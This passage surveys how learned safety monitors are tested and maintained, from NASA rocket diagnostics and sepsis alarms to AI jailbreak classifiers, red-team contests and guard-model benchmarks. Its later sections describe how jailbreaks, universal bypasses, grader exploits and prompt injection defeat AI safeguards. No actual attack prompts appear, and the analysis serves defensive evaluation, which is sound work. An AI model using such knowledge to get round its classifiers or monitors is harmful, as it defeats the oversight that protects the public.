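NASA took the same monitor further before the launch of Ares I-X, an uncrewed test rocket that flew in October 2009. In *Ares I-X Ground Diagnostic Prototype*, Schwabacher, Martin and colleagues describe a system that monitored the hydraulics for steering the first stage and the ground equipment used to test them. It ran the learned monitor alongside TEAMS, a model-based program that covered 893 ways the equipment could fail. Hand-written rules supplied TEAMS with its inputs.

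The team had no Ares I-X data during development, so it used recordings from flights of the Shuttle, whose boosters had nearly identical steering hardware. Because that hardware had rarely failed, the engineers inserted four simulated faults into the recordings: a fuel leak, an overheating pump, a hydraulic fluid leak and a stuck actuator.

Crude simulations might have made the monitor look better or worse than it was. Martin, Schwabacher and Matthews, in *Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Performance for the Ares I-X Ground Diagnostic Prototype*, checked this by simulating the fuel leak in two ways. In the simple version, the tank pressure fell in a straight line. In the realistic version, they calculated how nitrogen in the tank expands as it pushes liquid fuel out through a hole:

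p(t) ≈ p₀V₀ / (V₀^(3/2) + (3/2)CA√(2p₀V₀/ρ) · t)^(2/3)

Here p₀ and V₀ are the starting pressure and volume of the gas, A is the area of the hole, C is a coefficient for the flow through it, ρ is the density of the fuel and t is time. The pressure drops quickly at first and then more slowly. A second formula applies when the liquid falls below the hole and the gas escapes.

The extra realism made no appreciable difference. Larger leaks were easier to detect in both versions, and the error bars overlapped for both slow and fast leaks. This is reassuring, but it covers only one kind of fault. The engineers also set the straight line to reach atmospheric pressure at the time given by the physics, so the simple version had the right duration built in. A team without the physics would have had to guess it.

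The choice of background data mattered more. The area under the ROC curve was 0.999 with recordings from the launch pad but only 0.869 with recordings from the assembly building. Martin and colleagues explain that the pad recordings contained long quiet periods, with intense activity only in the last minute before launch. In the assembly building, the fuel leak raised the monitor's score little more than normal variation did. A developer could therefore improve the result just by adding quiet hours to the test data.

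Tuning on simulated faults also meant discarding measurements. The team removed 35 of the original 137 because of false alarms. To detect the stuck actuator, it had to discard almost everything except the difference between the commanded and actual positions. Martin and colleagues concede that removing measurements made the monitor less able to find unknown faults, which was the main reason for including it. They recommend using TEAMS for the stuck actuator instead.

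TEAMS was usually faster as well. In 21 trials where both programs detected the fault, TEAMS was faster in 13, level in 6 and slower in 2. It never took more than about five seconds, while the learned monitor twice took over three and a half minutes. However, the engineers had modelled these faults, so the comparison favours TEAMS.

### First contact with live data

The first readings from Ares I-X arrived about six weeks before launch, and both programs raised false alarms. In recent Shuttle tests, engineers had pinned the actuators to the nozzle, but the first Ares I-X test used detached actuators, which could move further than in any data the monitor had been given. The rules that fed TEAMS failed to track the tests because some ran in a different order. Shortly before launch, gaps in the data, which the team had expected only during flight, caused more false alarms.

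The differences from the Shuttle data came from how engineers ran the tests, not from the hardware. The rules had to infer from sensor readings which test was under way, and they were unlikely to recover from a wrong inference. The engineers then had to stop the software, set the mode by hand and restart it. Schwabacher and colleagues note that a real fault could also cause a wrong inference. For example, the rules could misclassify a leak that lowers the pressure beyond a valve as someone closing the valve. They want future rockets to transmit the current mode directly.

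After the launch, the team changed the software to detect gaps in the data and replayed the recording. This time TEAMS raised no false alarms. Returning to replay was the right response, but the result is weak evidence about the next launch because the engineers wrote the fix knowing what this recording contained.

The prototype was in effect running in shadow mode. Its results appeared on a console at one of the launch monitoring sites, but NASA had not certified the prototype, so nobody could use them for operational decisions. None of the modelled equipment failed during the live trial, so the trial produced useful evidence about false alarms but none about detection.

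### Longer inputs than the monitor was trained on

A chatbot's developers can collect live inputs much faster than a rocket team can, but they too may find that these inputs differ from the training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Since the model computes them anyway, running a probe takes very little extra compute.

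Kramár and colleagues built the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of them on short texts and then tested them on very long ones. The long inputs were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They made the harmful ones by placing a short harmful request before, after or among the code.

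| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, switched to the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe, using the best short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
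| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe looks usable on short texts but fails on long ones because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose each harmful token scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any text with an average above zero. A 40-token request with 20 harmful tokens averages 4.5, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens appear in a 900,000-token text, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses them.

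Using only the highest score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on long requests. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, about 0.01% of harmless 100-token requests cause a false alarm, compared with about 59% of harmless 900,000-token requests. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average, so one odd token has less effect.

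Training on long texts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Changing how the probe combined its scores gave a similar result without that expense.

Success on long texts didn't carry over to every other change. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Flash did. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* states at one point that a variant of the probe outperforms all the language models, but in its main results Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower overall error. Sending 8% of cases to Flash and leaving the rest to the probe worked better than using either alone, though with wide error bars.

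The findings informed Google's use of probes in the public version of Gemini. However, the published error rates come from prepared test sets, some of which were synthetic. Shadow mode would show how often real users send very long requests and how often the probe flags them. It would show much less about missed attacks, because someone would have to find those attacks first.

### A sepsis alarm outside its developer's tests

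Hospitals see many more unsafe cases. Epic, a medical records software company, sold hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

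Epic's sepsis model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 in the study, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the study's threshold, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the alarms were correct. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning hospitals do before deployment. A different threshold would have changed the number of missed cases and false alarms, but not the area under the curve.

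The result looks worse after accounting for timing. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model did little better than chance when they counted only scores from before clinicians began acting on a suspicion of sepsis. A model can perform well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, such as new tests in the patient's record, but an alarm at that point gives the doctor no new information.

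Other evidence is more favourable. In 2019, an emergency department in Cleveland randomly assigned 598 patients to ordinary care or to care in which staff and a pharmacist also saw the alarm. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) reports a median time to antibiotics of 2.3 hours with the alarm and 3.0 hours without it. Emergency patients arrive unassessed, so an early warning may help more in an emergency department than on a ward. The pharmacist's involvement may also explain part of the improvement.

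Epic released a revised model in 2022, so the 2021 figures are for an older version. It advised hospitals to train the new model on their own patients' data. Local training removes one cause of the poor results, but it also gives each hospital a different monitor, so validation at one hospital is only indirect evidence of how well the monitor at another works.

### From advice to maintenance credit

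Helicopter regulators have a formal process for moving monitoring systems from giving advice to being relied on. Operators began fitting health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) to offshore helicopters around 1990. Regulators approved the early systems on a "no hazard, no credit" basis, according to *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit*, an account of a 2015 symposium by the consultancy Aerossurance. This meant that the equipment would not endanger the helicopter, but its readings could not replace any required maintenance.

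To obtain maintenance credit, an applicant in the United States follows MG-15, a section of the FAA's advisory circular AC 29-2C. Buderath and Adhikari set out the route, which for a monitor of gearbox bearings would run as follows:

- **Criticality.** The applicant works out how serious the result would be if the monitor failed to warn of a damaged bearing. The more serious the result, the more dependable every part of the monitor has to be. A remaining inspection or another safeguard can reduce this requirement.
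- **Installation.** The airborne equipment must be fit for flight. The computers on the ground that analyse the data must be as dependable as the rest of the monitor. Because they run commercial software, the applicant also needs an independent way to verify their results.
- **Credit validation.** The applicant shows that it understands how bearings fail, then verifies and validates the method against criteria that the authority has approved. A method that fails goes back for redesign and repeats the earlier checks.
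- **Controlled introduction.** As in Cassidian's roadmap, the monitor enters service with its output treated only as advice.
- **Full use.** The monitor replaces the agreed maintenance task. Instructions for training, operation and upkeep cover anything that could change with time or use.

### Why credits were rare

Brian Larder and colleagues reported in a 2007 conference paper, cited by Buderath and Adhikari, that these systems had earned very few credits and that the guidance was largely untested. Aerossurance blames a perception that certification would be highly problematic, because some people read MG-15 as placing onerous demands on the ground software. At the 2015 symposium, the FAA said it planned to drop the references to independent verification and to the airborne software standard DO-178 for that software.

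The rarity of serious damage was probably an obstacle alongside paperwork, since an applicant may wait years for enough cases to validate a monitor. Credits based on how a helicopter has flown avoid part of this problem because the system has to record manoeuvres instead of detecting damage. Airbus Helicopters found that some parts had life limits of only half or a third of what realistic use would justify. By 2015, Sikorsky had used recorded data to extend the lives of individual main rotor hubs.

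EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) no longer recognises the FAA's MG-15 for certifying vibration monitors, which detect damage to rotors and gearboxes from their vibration, and replaces it with EASA's own guidance. That guidance distinguishes between monitors that provide extra information, monitors required by an operating rule (for example, on offshore flights) and monitors that earn credit. The documents for a monitor that only adds information must state that it brings no safety benefit and may not replace any existing task on which safety depends.

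When a monitor is used for credit, EASA sets its safety target by the harm that undetected damage would cause. An applicant can argue for a lower target by keeping an independent inspection that offers at least one good chance to find the damage, and the target can be lower still if there are two or more chances. The applicant can also argue for a lower target by showing that the damage seldom begins, which means no more than once in 100,000 flight hours for a failure that could be catastrophic.

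EASA also warns about service records from parts that operators replaced early. Suppose operators have always replaced a bearing after 1,000 hours and have hardly ever found damage. If the monitor's credit then lets the bearing run for 2,000 hours, the old record doesn't cover the second thousand.

These rules give applicants a clearer route, but they don't supply the missing cases of damage. In 2025, Meissner and colleagues still described the introduction of health management across aviation as slow, even though maintenance can account for up to 20% of an airline's direct operating costs and mechanics find nothing to repair in most scheduled tasks.

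### Detecting drift in service

Drift is a distribution shift that develops while the monitor is in use. The easiest check compares live inputs with the range the tests covered. For example, if a probe's developers tested it only on requests under 10,000 tokens, they can count how many live requests are longer. They can also track the number of alarms, the average score and the share of missing readings.

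Such checks work well for false alarms but can miss a large drop in detection. For the chatbot that receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, the classifier raises about 5,095 flags, of which 95 are correct. If attackers find a new trick and the detection rate drops from 95% to 60%, the daily number of flags falls by 35, which is about half the size of its random variation.

Some teams send known harmful requests through the live system every day. This quickly exposes a broken connection, a wrong threshold or the accidental release of an old version. It doesn't expose new ways to evade the classifier, because an unchanged classifier gives an old request the same score as before. To find those, developers need fresh attacks, outside reports or people who read requests that the classifier let through.

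A drift alarm also needs a person to interpret it. A gradual change in a gyroscope's readings may mean that the sensor is ageing, that operators are using the spacecraft differently, or that the gyroscope is wearing out. Retraining is a sensible response to the first two, but it would hide the gyroscope's wear.

### Labels that arrive late or never

To calculate a detection rate in service, engineers need to know which cases were actually unsafe. With machines, they may find out only months later, when a part fails or somebody takes it apart.

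Late labels can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose 20 faults begin in the spring. The monitor flags 12, and inspectors confirm them within days. The other 8 go unnoticed until the parts fail in the autumn. Reviewers in June would calculate a detection rate of 100%, because they would know of only the first 12 faults. By December they would know of all 20, and the rate would drop to 60%. Engineers should judge each period only after most of its faults have had time to appear. If they have retrained the monitor by then, the figure will describe the old version.

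For the chatbot, most of the harmful requests that the classifier misses are never labeled. The classifier lets through about 995,000 requests a day, of which 5 are harmful. A daily random sample of 10,000 of these would include a harmful request only about once every 20 days. Reviewers will find more by reading requests that scored just below the threshold, but they will miss attacks that the classifier rates as completely safe. A small random sample is worth keeping because it can include such attacks, even though it will usually contain no harmful requests.

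### Alarms that change the outcome

When doctors act on a correct alarm and prevent the harm, the records can make the alarm look false. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 25 cases. The records then show 15 correct alarms and 85 false ones. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it trains the model to rate patients like those 25 as low risk.

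The error can also go in the opposite direction. An alarm may prompt doctors to order tests that find mild infections nobody would otherwise have recorded. Flagged patients then seem to have more sepsis, partly because staff tested them more.

Data from shadow mode avoid both effects, so they are worth storing before the alarms go live. Later, a hospital can show the alarm for a random half of patients and compare the two groups, as the Cleveland emergency department did. Such a trial is acceptable only while nobody knows whether the alarm helps. Aircraft engineers have a better option. They can dismantle a part that the monitor rejected, look for damage, and score the alarm by the part's condition, whether or not the part would have failed.

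### Going back to an earlier version

A team needs a way to undo a bad update to a learned monitor, which means keeping the old weights, threshold, preprocessing code and alarm-response settings together. Restoring only the old threshold would pair it with the new weights, a combination that nobody has tested.

Rolling back to an old version of a monitor can fail if something it depends on has changed. For example, an old probe is useless once the developers have replaced the language model it was trained on, and a gyroscope monitor may no longer accept the telemetry after a sensor upgrade. Teams should rehearse the rollback and check that the old version still runs on current data.

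An older version also doesn't help against drift, since it learned from even older data. It may be better in that case to reduce the monitor's authority, for example from automatic action to advice. This works only if people still have the time and skill to take over. An airline that has dismissed its inspectors, for example, can't immediately return to manual inspections.

Developers can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it gradually. If the chatbot's new classifier first handles 1% of requests, it will wrongly refuse about 50 a day at the usual false-positive rate, so developers will soon notice a sharp rise. The same 1% contains only about one harmful request a day, so a gradual release gives little warning of missed attacks.

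### Approving retraining in advance

Retraining creates a problem for any authority that approves a particular version. If every update needs a new review, developers may leave a medical monitor unchanged long after its patient population has changed, but without such reviews the version in use may soon have little in common with the approved one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to solve this with predetermined change control plans. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve them in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a plan along with the device, describing the intended changes and the method for making and testing them, and assessing their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

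For a sepsis alarm, the plan might allow yearly retraining on recent patients. It would specify where the data come from, who checks the labels, which patients the developers set aside for testing, and the lowest acceptable detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. If the retrained model fell short, the old one would stay in service. Extending the alarm from adults to newborn babies would be a different use, normally requiring a new review.

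This approach suits routine retraining, where developers know in advance what could go wrong and how to test for it. It is less suitable when an update responds to something new, because the agreed tests may not cover the reason for the update. The FDA approves the procedure before anyone has seen the result, so the approach relies heavily on good tests and on the manufacturer applying them honestly.

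Even an honest manufacturer can pass by luck if it retrains until one version succeeds. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points and found that results could vary substantially. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts and requires new test cases for the final check.

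## Testing classifiers against people who try to defeat them

People who want a chatbot's help with a nerve agent can change their request and try again when it refuses, whereas a worn gyroscope gives the same readings whether or not it is monitored. A "jailbreak" is an input that gets a harmful answer out of a language model despite its safeguards. Because attackers search for jailbreaks deliberately, a detection rate from last month's test set may be based on requests that they no longer send.

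### What a block rate leaves out

Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of the jailbreaks in a fixed test set. An attacker who tries 20 different jailbreaks, each with a 5% chance of success, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding one that works. This is a rough estimate, because real attempts tend to resemble one another. The attacker then reuses the jailbreak that worked, and anyone who reads about it online can use it too. The classifier now blocks almost none of these people's attempts, although it still scores 95% on the test set.

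Developers use red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a safeguard fail. The simplest measure is effort, the hours or attempts that skilled people need to find a bypass. Another is breadth, the share of a set of harmful questions that one bypass gets the model to answer. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the questions in a field. This is the main worry for weapons, because a novice trying to build one needs help with many steps.

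Testers also compare the answers obtained through a bypass with those of the same model without safeguards, because a bypass often makes the model less competent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two bypasses on a set of hard science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They find the difference concerning because it suggests that attackers could develop a bypass that reduces accuracy less.

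The harm from a bypass also depends on how long it keeps working. If 20 people a day use one, and the developer takes ten days to notice it and one day to repair it, attackers get 220 person-days of use. Halving the repair time prevents 10 of these, while halving the detection time prevents 100.

Different developers' red-team results are hard to compare because each developer sets its own questions and pass marks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first version of a common framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is. The framework covers cybersecurity safeguards.

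### Inputs, outputs and activations

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds, built at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token and stops it once a score passes the threshold, so users don't have to wait for a check of the finished text.

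Training such a classifier is awkward, because the label says whether the whole answer is harmful while the classifier has to judge unfinished ones. Sharma and colleagues used this score at token t:

score = (1 − ω) × (probability at token t) + ω × (highest probability so far)

At the start of training ω is 0, so the classifier learns from every token and training is stable. ω rises to 1 by three quarters of the way through. By then the score reflects real use, where one high value stops the answer and later harmless text can't restart it.

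An exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together. Anthropic adopted this design after testers found harmful conversations in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful by itself.

Probes, which read the model's internal activations, are much cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In training they average the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, much as Google's selected probe did over ten. They also weight each position in the training loss by

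exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at token t, the sum runs over all positions and τ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences. Equal weights would teach the probe to be half suspicious of that opening, whereas these weights largely ignore positions with low scores. They also penalise confident false alarms heavily.

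### Chaining cheap and expensive checks

A chain runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

In the first chain that Cunningham and colleagues built, a small classifier screened every conversation and passed about 10% to a large one, which used about three times as much compute. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the chain uses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for running the large classifier on everything. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of conversations. This reduces the average to 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units, about an eighth of 1.3, which agrees with the saving they measured.

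Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check, because a flag there leads only to a closer look. But the second check never receives the harmful conversations that the first one misses. If the first check flags 98% of harmful conversations and the second catches 95% of those, the two together catch 93%. Developers therefore set the first threshold low and accept the extra computing.

In Anthropic's final design, the second stage combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the large classifier's, weighted 0.45. Combining them helps if the probe and the classifier miss different attacks. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. In the experiments comparing combinations, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same attacks they used to report the results. This slightly overstates the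 combination's performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model trained without refusals wrote requests and answers for each category. Other programs translated and paraphrased these, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generated new attacks. Contractors also wrote harmless requests, which helped to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new training data. The list is also a written policy they can verify the classifier against.

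The paper reports on two systems, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | Programs running prepared jailbreaks |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Blocked over 95%, against 14% without classifiers |
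| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing | High, with no figure given | 23.7% |

People spent thousands of hours attacking a system that refused nearly half of all traffic, too much for any company to sell it. The usable version's 95% result comes only from automated tests. Its increase in refusals is also uncertain, because the measured 0.38% is 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled and was not statistically significant.

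Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack the prototype. It offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. The 4,720 hours are an estimate from usage logs and surveys, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. An automated grader counted an answer if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers that met this standard for more than six of the ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report met the standard for more than five.

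Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the contest sought a single universal jailbreak, because a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that partial answers are of limited use for a long process. If each of ten steps independently has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. They present this kind of calculation as an illustration, and their own data cast doubt on the assumption that every step is equally difficult, since only four reports answered the hardest question while more than 30 answered the easiest. Someone who has nine of the ten steps could also look for the last one in a library, so Willison's objection has merit.

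The contest also exposed weaknesses outside the classifiers. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grader, and Sharma and colleagues believe those answers were much less helpful than their scores indicated. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until they found that a fault in the surrounding software had sent users up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the output. They didn't count this against the classifier because it had worked. An assessment of the whole safety layer should count it, because the user received the text.

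### What the public demonstration found

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

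The earlier contest had found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. A report on the demonstration at the end of the fifth day would have been just as reassuring, so such results should always be reported with the number of hours and people involved. The public test also revealed more problems with grading. The grader, a language model, refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for one question. Rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

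Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who kept setting off alarms and updated the classifiers. On the other hand, participants had only a week, while real attackers have longer.

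### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues retested the older design and tested three new ones. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This partly addresses Willison's objection, because a bypass no longer has to be universal to count.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk bypasses found | Share of traffic refused |
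|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower computing overhead. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the version in the 2025 paper.

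In the newer measurements, the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the old design's 0.073%, but slightly higher than the rates of the two designs just before it. Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop compares the 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, which is uncertain. The 0.05% comes from a month in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts every flagged request. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

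The evidence for greater robustness rests on very few bypasses. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old design, testers would find about four bypasses on average in 226,000 attempts, but they would still find two or fewer about one time in five. If the final system were no better, they would find 3.7 on average, and one or none about one time in eight. The evidence is strongest for the middle chain, where the old rate predicts about 11 bypasses and testers found 5. A count that low would occur by chance about one time in 20. These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the old rate is exact. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

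Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the middle chain either. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure of paid volunteers to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a well-equipped expert team would also fail.

Testers spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They would have had a 63% chance of finding none even if one turned up every 3,700 hours on average, as in the public demonstration. The people and systems differed, so the comparison is rough. The single high-risk bypass took 30 hours to find, which suggests the system would stop casual attackers.

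### Comparing guard models from different developers

Developers who can't build their own classifiers can use another company's guard model or ask a general language model whether a request is harmful. A series of benchmarks called BELLS compares these options. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed separate tests for well-known failures and for failures that are new to the guard. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) reported that simply asking a general model easily outperformed the specialised products on the market, some of which missed nearly all harmful questions that users asked directly.

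Specialised guards have since caught up on plain harmful requests. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells guard models, tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. The tests covered plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, which hides instructions for the model in its input. The table gives some of the leading results.

| Task | System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
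|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

The best specialised guards and the best general models detect about the same share of harmful requests, and the typical specialised guard is about five times faster. In the jailbreak tests, specialised detectors raise far more false alarms than general models. This is partly because Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request as harmless even when it looks like a jailbreak, and detectors that react to the form flag it anyway. A company that wants to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak would score these systems differently.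 No general model detected more than 69.2% of prompt injections, though they were asked to judge harm and their instructions didn't mention injection.

Newer general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching many more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless requests in the jailbreak tests, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while the detection rate only rose from 76.6% to 77.7%.

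The benchmark nearly produced a misleading winner. In the first run, a small guard model from Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system. Another Mistral model had written the synthetic test requests, and Waibl and colleagues suspected that the guard was detecting that model's writing style. After an unrelated model paraphrased the requests, the guard's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

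A false-positive rate of 0.0% on the input test is also weak evidence that a classifier rarely blocks harmless requests. The test has only 300 harmless requests, all of them clear-cut, so that score can't rule out a true rate of 1%. At 1%, a chatbot with a million requests a day would wrongly refuse 10,000 of them, compared with 500 at Anthropic's rate of 0.05%. The test is too small to tell these two rates apart.

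BELLS-O is a fixed test, so it has the same weakness as the 95% block rate. Waibl and colleagues disguised the same base requests in 13 ways, but they didn't adapt attacks to particular guards or spread them over several turns. The averages also hide large gaps. For one kind of disguise, the median detection rate was 11.6%, and 17 of 19 systems caught less than half. A poor score is a good reason to reject a guard, but a high score only justifies paying people to attack it. The benchmark leaves out Constitutional Classifiers because Anthropic doesn't offer them as a separate product.

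### The UK institute's five steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published advice in February 2025 on how developers should organise such evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps, which for the chatbot would run as follows:

1. State the requirement. The developer turns a usage rule such as "users may not seek help with chemical weapons" into a claim about the safeguards, which must prevent users from getting that help. It also names the attackers it has in mind, for example novices working alone, and any assumptions.
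2. Describe the safeguards. Some act on the conversation, like the classifiers. Others control access, like identity checks. A third group, such as a programme for finding and repairing new bypasses, keeps the rest effective. The advice doesn't cover theft of the model itself.
3. Collect evidence. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or of single parts, fixed test sets, and automated attacks. The institute wants outsiders either to gather some of the evidence or to check the developer's own.
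4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong enough at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. The institute sees value in letting outsiders criticise the written justification and in publishing it, with sensitive parts removed.

The post on the principles sets no pass mark, such as a minimum number of red-team hours, so two developers could follow every step yet accept very different risks. But the steps make it harder to present a block rate without saying which attackers the classifier is supposed to stop.

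Anthropic has done part of the fourth step. In a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic announced that the bounty programme would move to the newly released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums.

### When a red-team result expires

A red-team result shows how well a system resisted the attackers of one period. Attackers later learn from each other, get better tools and spend more hours on a system than any contest can fund. For example, the 2025 contest found no universal jailbreak for the prototype of the original Constitutional Classifiers, but later testing by Cunningham and colleagues found four for their version of that design, after an average of 27 hours each. A developer who still cited the contest result would overstate the design's robustness.

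Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, argue that a developer can make claims about its future conduct as well as about the classifier. They describe an imaginary developer whose red team continues to attack the system after release. For each red-team member, the developer plots the time spent on evasion against the number of harmful requests fulfilled. In a separate test, it estimates how much time attackers lose when it bans their accounts.

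The developer then estimates how many people would still put in that much time, and how much harm they could do. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that this estimate ties the red team's findings to a threshold for action. If the curves show that evasion is becoming easier, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk reaches its limit. Clymer and colleagues allow a month for this, though they call the figure arbitrary. Their hypothetical developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours.

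This is a better claim than "nobody has broken the classifier", because a new bypass doesn't automatically refute it. But it depends on the developer finding bypasses about as soon as attackers do. People who sell or quietly use a bypass have no reason to report it, and an attack the classifier misses sets off no alarm for the developer to find in the records. Practices from computer security may help. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published work on adapting software vulnerability reporting to AI safeguards.

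Repair also comes too late for information that has already leaked. Clymer and colleagues accept this and require an upper limit on the harm that could follow within a month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. They define a serious misuse attempt as one that takes a novice more than two weeks, so a quick repair could interrupt many attempts partway through. This argument is much weaker when one complete answer is enough to cause the harm. If a month without safeguards would exceed the limit, rapid repair can't support the safety claim, and the developer needs safeguards that hold without it.

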